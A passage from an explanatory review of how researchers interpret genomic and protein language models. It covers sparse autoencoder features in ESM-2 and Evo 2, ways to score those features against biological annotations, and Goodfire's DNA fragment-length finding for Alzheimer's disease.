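- Among the six tissues, only the liver produced appreciable amounts of A1CF.
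- Short sequences that A1CF binds were more common near exons regulated in the liver, especially about 200 bases downstream.
- In mice without a working A1CF gene, splicing in the liver changed, and the affected exons overlapped significantly with those that the liver splices differently from other tissues.
- PAR-CLIP, another method for locating proteins on RNA in cells, showed A1CF bound near both groups of exons, again most noticeably about 200 bases downstream.

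The knockout and binding data are the strongest evidence. The motif evidence is weak by itself, because the team searched for three sequences of only three bases (AAU, UAA and AUU), and random RNA contains one of them about every 21 bases. The knockout and binding data came from another laboratory, which published them while Jha and colleagues were preparing their paper, so the network can't have influenced the experiment. But that laboratory had already reported altered splicing in about 80 genes, so biologists would have learned of A1CF's role in splicing without the network. Jha and colleagues added the connection between A1CF and liver-specific splicing.

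They call A1CF a key, direct regulator of that pattern. The binding data give good support for "direct", but "key" is harder to judge because a significant overlap between two sets of exons doesn't show what share of liver-specific splicing A1CF controls. The team also couldn't find a clear rule for when A1CF promotes an exon and when it suppresses one. They found binding downstream of both promoted and suppressed exons, and suspect that other proteins or features of the exon determine the outcome.

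## Can features inside genome language models be checked in the same way?

Only in part, because a genome language model has no measurement to explain, and nobody can say in advance which patterns it ought to contain. (The audit by Zhou and colleagues used three such models, but the team first adapted them to predict binding, which supplied the missing measurement.)

A genome language model learns to predict bases, and some of the information that helps has little to do with gene regulation. Species differ in their share of G and C, so identifying the species helps prediction. Recognising repeated DNA also helps, because once a network has recognised the start of a common retrotransposon, the next few hundred bases are easy to predict.

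Karollus, Hingerl and colleagues (2024) could see some of this directly in *Species-aware DNA language models capture regulatory elements and their evolution*, because they gave their networks a label for the species of each sequence. During training, the networks learned a list of numbers for each label. The direction in which these lists varied most accounted for about 10% of the variance and closely followed G and C content (a correlation of −0.86). Species of the same taxonomic class also had more similar lists. A researcher can therefore extract a feature that the network really uses and learn from it only that a stretch of DNA is GC-rich or comes from a particular group of fungi.

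### Do the representations contain regulatory patterns?

A genome language model represents each position in a sequence as a long list of numbers, which it uses to make its prediction. Tang, Somia and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the representational power of pre-trained DNA language models for regulatory genomics*, asked whether these representations contain more usable information about gene regulation than the bases themselves. They kept the weights of four models fixed and trained small convolutional networks on the models' representations, and similar networks on the raw sequence.

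Raw sequence predicted enhancer activity in two human cell lines better than the representations of three of the four models did. The exception was GPN, which Tang and colleagues had trained on the human genome. Raw sequence was also modestly better than the same three models' representations at predicting the binding of ten transcription factors. As a control, the team predicted binding from Nucleotide Transformer's summary of each sequence. For every protein except CTCF, the summary did about as well as a count of the sequence's pairs of adjacent bases. The team concludes that the representations preserve the sequence well enough for another network to learn motifs from them, but probably don't mark the motifs explicitly.

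This matters when searching such a model for motif features. If the GATA1 motif doesn't turn up, the search may have failed, or the model may never have represented the motif separately. The result is limited because none of the four models is close to Evo 2 in size. It is also limited because, on the enhancer data, adjusting the models' own weights made them perform as well as the best network trained from scratch.

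The main reply so far comes from work on bacteria. In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell bacterial DNA from the DNA of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. They compared trained models with copies that had random weights, using the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. Nucleotide Transformer scored 0.95 with trained weights and 0.58 with random ones, and GENERanno scored 0.98 and 0.42. Lindsey and colleagues argue that earlier studies found little benefit from training because their tests were too easy. That may be true of some of those studies, but telling a phage from a bacterium is a different problem from predicting an enhancer's activity in a liver cell. They also report that the weakest models were those trained mostly on human DNA.

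Evo 2 has also done well on human disease variants. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, trained a light classifier on Evo 2's unchanged representations. The company claims on its *Life Sciences* page that this achieved state-of-the-art results on 839,000 variants from the ClinVar database. Many ClinVar variants lie in protein-coding sequence, so strong results on this database are compatible with weaker results on enhancers.

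### Motifs recovered in an unseen yeast

Karollus and colleagues made regulatory patterns easier to learn by training their networks only on the DNA next to genes, from 806 fungal species separated by more than 500 million years of evolution. They trained one network on the 1,000 bases before each coding sequence and another on the 300 bases after it. They left the whole genus of baker's yeast out of the training data, then tested the networks on baker's yeast using the label of a related species.

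They hid bases and checked how often the networks predicted them correctly. The networks were no better on average across all bases than simple methods based on the frequencies of short sequences. But inside the motif of Puf3, a protein that binds the end of some RNAs, the second network predicted bases almost as well as a comparison with the yeast's closest relatives. Clustering the confidently predicted bases with TF-MoDISco recovered the motifs of Puf3, Whi3 (another RNA-binding protein) and several transcription factors.

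That recovery is a positive control, and not a demanding one. STREME, an ordinary motif-finding program, recovered a similar number of known motifs. The networks' sensitivity to context is more interesting:

- They predicted Puf3 motifs better inside the part of the gene that the cell copies into RNA than just beyond it, where Puf3 would have no RNA to bind.
- They predicted the motif of the yeast protein Rap1 better than shuffled versions of it in close relatives of baker's yeast, but generally not in species without a recognisable Rap1 protein.
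- Among copies of the motif of the transcription factor Tbf1, they predicted the bound ones better, and this separated bound from unbound copies more accurately than a standard conservation score did.

The team also trained a linear model on the representations to predict how long yeast RNAs last. In silico mutagenesis and clustering then gave four motifs, all already known. The Puf4 motif and the "efficiency element" have known effects on RNA. Puf3 and Whi3 were among four motifs that an earlier study had found with the same data, but the analysis missed that study's other two.

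Karollus and colleagues chose fungi, a favourable case, partly because fungal genes depend less on distant control sequences. Much of the sequence that controls a fungal gene lies within a few hundred bases of it.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Clustering predictions shows which bases a network finds predictable. To study what it represents internally, researchers have to deal with the fact that any single number in a representation usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the representation as a sum of many possible directions, of which only a few are active at a time. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, applied one to ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, and replaced 320 numbers per amino acid with 10,240 features. If x is the original list of numbers, the autoencoder's reconstruction is

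x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how strongly the feature is active (never below zero) and b is a constant. Training minimises

loss = Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Some autoencoders instead limit the number of active features. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes one that keeps exactly 64 of 16,384 features active for each amino acid. The Evo 2 autoencoder applies its limit to a whole batch of positions, so some bases can have more active features than others.

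A toy example shows why the features need not match a biologist's concepts. Suppose a representation has two numbers, a tRNA gene adds 3 to the first, and GC-rich sequence adds 4 to the second. With a separate feature for each, a GC-rich tRNA gene produces activities of 3 and 4 and a penalty of 7λ. A single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) with an activity of 5 also reconstructs (3, 4) exactly, with a penalty of 5λ. If tRNA genes in the training data are nearly always GC-rich, training will tend to produce the merged feature because its penalty is lower.

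### Scoring a feature against annotation

A feature has no filter to convert into a motif, so researchers usually compare the places where it is active with the places that an annotation marks. Precision is the share of the feature's active positions that lie inside marked elements. Recall is the share of the marked elements that the feature finds, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

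Suppose an annotation lists 20 binding sites of 10 bases each. A feature is active on 40 bases, of which 32 lie inside sites (two in each of 16 sites) and 8 lie elsewhere. Precision is 32/40, or 0.80. Recall is 32/200, or 0.16, when counted by base, which gives an F1 of 0.27. When counted by site, recall is 16/20, or 0.80, and F1 is 0.80.

Simon and Zou count recall by element because counting by position penalizes a feature that marks only a small part of each element. One of their features fires at two positions in each member of a protein family and nowhere else. The family's domain is hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature's recall by position was 0.011.

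The more lenient count can give a feature too high a score when the element is common. Close to 90% of the bases in a typical bacterium code for protein. A feature that fired at random on 1% of bases would have a precision of about 0.9 for coding sequence and would hit nearly every gene at least once, for an F1 of about 0.95. Rare elements such as tRNA genes don't have this problem.

Errors in the annotation, by contrast, lower the score. If six of the eight stray bases in the example lie in three real but unannotated sites, the true precision is 0.95, recall is 19/23 and F1 is 0.88.

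Picking the best of many scores also tends to give an inflated score. Simon and Zou compared 10,240 features per layer with 433 concepts from the protein database Swiss-Prot at five activity thresholds, which makes about 22 million combinations. They chose the best pairs of features and concepts using half of their proteins and reported the scores on the other half, which removes most of the inflation. They also repeated the procedure on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. No feature from the shuffled network matched a biological concept, but hundreds matched single amino acids.

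That control casts doubt on some results in DNA. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) found features for single bases in HyenaDNA, a small genome language model. They also found features that matched transcription factor sites from JASPAR with fairly high precision but variable recall. A shuffled network might well produce the single-base features. The JASPAR matches are more interesting, but two of the three highlighted motifs belong to the C2H2 zinc finger class. Many proteins in that class bind retrotransposons, so a feature for a common repeat could match their motifs too.

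### The features found in Evo 2

In *Interpreting Evo 2*, Goodfire describes training autoencoders on the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2, using an even mix of bacterial and more complex genomes. The team focused on layer 26 of 32 because, on a first look, it had the most interesting biological features. This is reasonable, but it means the choice of layer depended partly on agreement with known biology.

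The features matched a wide range of annotations:

- coding sequences;
- the boundaries between exons and introns;
- genes for tRNAs and ribosomal RNAs;
- DNA that encodes α-helices and β-sheets, the common local shapes in proteins;
- prophages (phage genomes inserted into a bacterium's chromosome) and other sequence derived from viruses.

The list is so familiar partly because of how the team searched. In one method, they subtracted each feature's average activation over non-coding bases from its average over coding bases, then examined the features with the largest differences. The subtraction removes features that are active throughout, such as one for *E. coli* DNA. But a search that starts from an annotation can't find features that match no annotation. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, a public viewer built on 100 bacterial genomes, likewise displays features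 that correspond to known concepts and ranks them by accuracy. It doesn't show what share of the dictionary's 32,768 features match no known concept.

Human DNA has been harder than these examples suggest. In *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Evo 2's features beat its raw representations on 42 of 55 tests against human annotations, and 26 of those features had an F1 above 0.7.

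Lindsey and colleagues independently tested feature 19746, which the Evo 2 team had linked to prophages, on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it fired cleanly on the prophages, and in others it was noisy or fired elsewhere. After the researchers smoothed and clustered the signal, its Matthews correlation averaged 0.64, compared with 0.68 for a classifier trained for the task on Evo 2's representations and about 0.79 for the best conventional tool. The feature emerged without labels and came close to the trained classifier, so it does capture something about prophages, but its clean examples overstate its reliability.

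### When the annotation is missing

When a feature activates outside the annotation, the feature may be wrong or the annotation may be incomplete. Protein databases overlap, so researchers can often tell which by checking a second one. Simon and Zou found a feature that marks one amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and a second database, InterPro, listed a Nudix motif for the remaining protein. Another feature activated on an unlabelled peptidase S1 domain, which InterPro also confirmed.

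Both are recovered patterns, since the answer was already in another database. In a third case, a feature for enzymes that attach sugars went further by suggesting where unlabelled proteins bind their targets, though Simon and Zou say these sites still need validation. They report individual cases, but not how often a stray activation reflects a missing label.

*Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) made the search systematic. The study used more than 20 annotation sources and compared the three-dimensional structures of the regions where a feature fires. It identified at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a classification of protein shapes. It also found that 615 of 10,240 features picked out consistent structures in proteins with no annotation. Structure is a particularly useful check because the language model learned only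 from sequences.

DNA has fewer such second sources to check against. When Lindsey and colleagues scanned their 80 genomes with several genome language models, they found 305 candidate regions outside the annotated prophages and inspected each by hand. They judged 22 to be likely phages and 92 to be possible ones. One of the likely phages, a 44,000-base stretch in the bacterium *Gordonia iterans*, had eight genes for the virus's head and ten for its tail. Most of the other regions showed weak signs of phage or were other kinds of mobile DNA.

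So about 7% of the apparent errors were probably gaps in the annotation, and up to 37% may have been. But the reviewers recognised phages by their genes, so they would have classed a phage with genes unlike any known ones as a weak signal. The candidates also came from models the team had trained on labelled phage DNA, so they show less about what a genome language model learns by itself.

### Split concepts and borrowed names

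Nagai and colleagues point out that individual features often hold fragments or mixtures of concepts. In an example of splitting from *InterPLM*, three features in one layer carried the same label, for a barrel-shaped receptor in bacterial membranes. One was specific to that receptor (F1 of 0.998), and the other two also fired on other barrels (0.79 and 0.61). At most 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept, and they covered no more than 143 concepts. Counting features therefore overstates how much biology a network has learned, as does counting Basset's twelve CTCF filters.

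The share of features with a label depends just as heavily on the rule for giving one.

| Study | When a feature counts as labelled | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | It predicts a Swiss-Prot concept well | Under 20% |
| Setlur and colleagues | Any of several kinds of annotation predicts it better than chance | 87–95% |
| *RumiFold* | It predicts a concept better than an untrained dictionary does | 13.7% |

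The first two rows cover the same small version of ESM-2 and dictionaries of the same size. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, added the local shape of the protein chain to the usual databases, which explains part of the difference in results. Their threshold explains much of the rest. A typical feature is active on about 1% of amino acids, so even a weak predictor can beat chance by a statistically significant margin, and they warn that significance does not measure predictive strength. In *RumiFold* (2026), 1.1% of the features in an untrained dictionary still received labels, which is a useful baseline.

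A language model can suggest labels for the remaining features. Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins that activate a feature to different degrees, with their Swiss-Prot entries, and asked it to describe the feature. Claude then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other proteins. Over 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.72.

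These descriptions can cover features that no database label fits, such as one for an unusual helix made of β-strands. But Claude also had the Swiss-Prot entries for the test proteins, so part of the 0.72 may reflect how informative those entries are. Claude also takes its names from existing literature. It can say that a feature fires on every third glycine, but if the feature marks a binding site for an undescribed protein, the nearest familiar name is likely to be wrong. The problem is worse with DNA, because a language model can make little of raw bases without annotation.

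Incomplete catalogues limit every method that matches features to named biological elements. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, 2025) treats features that help predictions but have no known function as testable hypotheses about unknown mechanisms.

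Most of this evidence is overlap between features and known biology, which doesn't show that the network uses the features. Simon and Zou tested for use with three features that activate on every third position in collagen-like repeats, where glycine recurs. When they raised these features at one glycine, the network became more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Raising features for glycine in general affected only the position where they were raised. Similar control over Evo 2 was still at an early stage when Goodfire described it in February 2025.

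### DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) bases a claim of discovery on the internal features of an epigenetic model. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, had built the model, Pleiades, which has 7 billion weights and reads DNA together with its methylation (small chemical marks on the bases). With an added classifier, it could detect Alzheimer's disease from the DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood. To find out what the classifier relied on, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer and used gradients to trace the diagnosis to the autoencoder's features. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

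The team had expected methylation to dominate, so they were not simply finding what they were looking for. Fragment length also makes biological sense. DNA wrapped around one nucleosome, with its linker, is about 167 bases long, and Pleiades appeared to represent lengths near that value distinctively.

They then trained a simple classifier on fragment lengths alone, without the network. They measured length in seven ways in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate inputs, and kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 resampled versions of the training data. They trained the classifier on 81 people and tested it on 25 people from a separate study called OPTIMA.

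| Inputs to the simple classifier | AUROC on the 25 test subjects | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length probably does better than guessing, but the intervals overlap too much to show, with only 25 people, that it beats methylation. The combined classifier failed on Parkinson's disease (0.51), which suggests that the signal isn't common to all diseases that destroy neurons.

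Cancer researchers were already using fragment length in 2019, so the new part of Goodfire's finding is the link between this known kind of signal and Alzheimer's. Goodfire says nobody had systematically applied fragment length to the disease, and cites two reviews of blood DNA in neurological disease, from 2023 and 2025. Two reviews are weak support for that claim, because a review can easily miss a small study or a recent preprint.

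Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could track the disease itself or merely correlate with something else, such as how the samples were collected. For instance, blood that stands too long before processing picks up long DNA from its own white cells. The success on a second cohort is some evidence against this kind of fault, but both cohorts come from Oxford. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire more boldly calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. Prima Mente was also Goodfire's customer, which is another reason to wait for other groups to test the result.

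Judged by the standards for an unmatched motif, fragment length has passed one small test outside the network, and studies of larger cohorts are under way. The most informative cohorts would come from hospitals that collect and store blood differently, because an artefact of handling would be unlikely to recur there.
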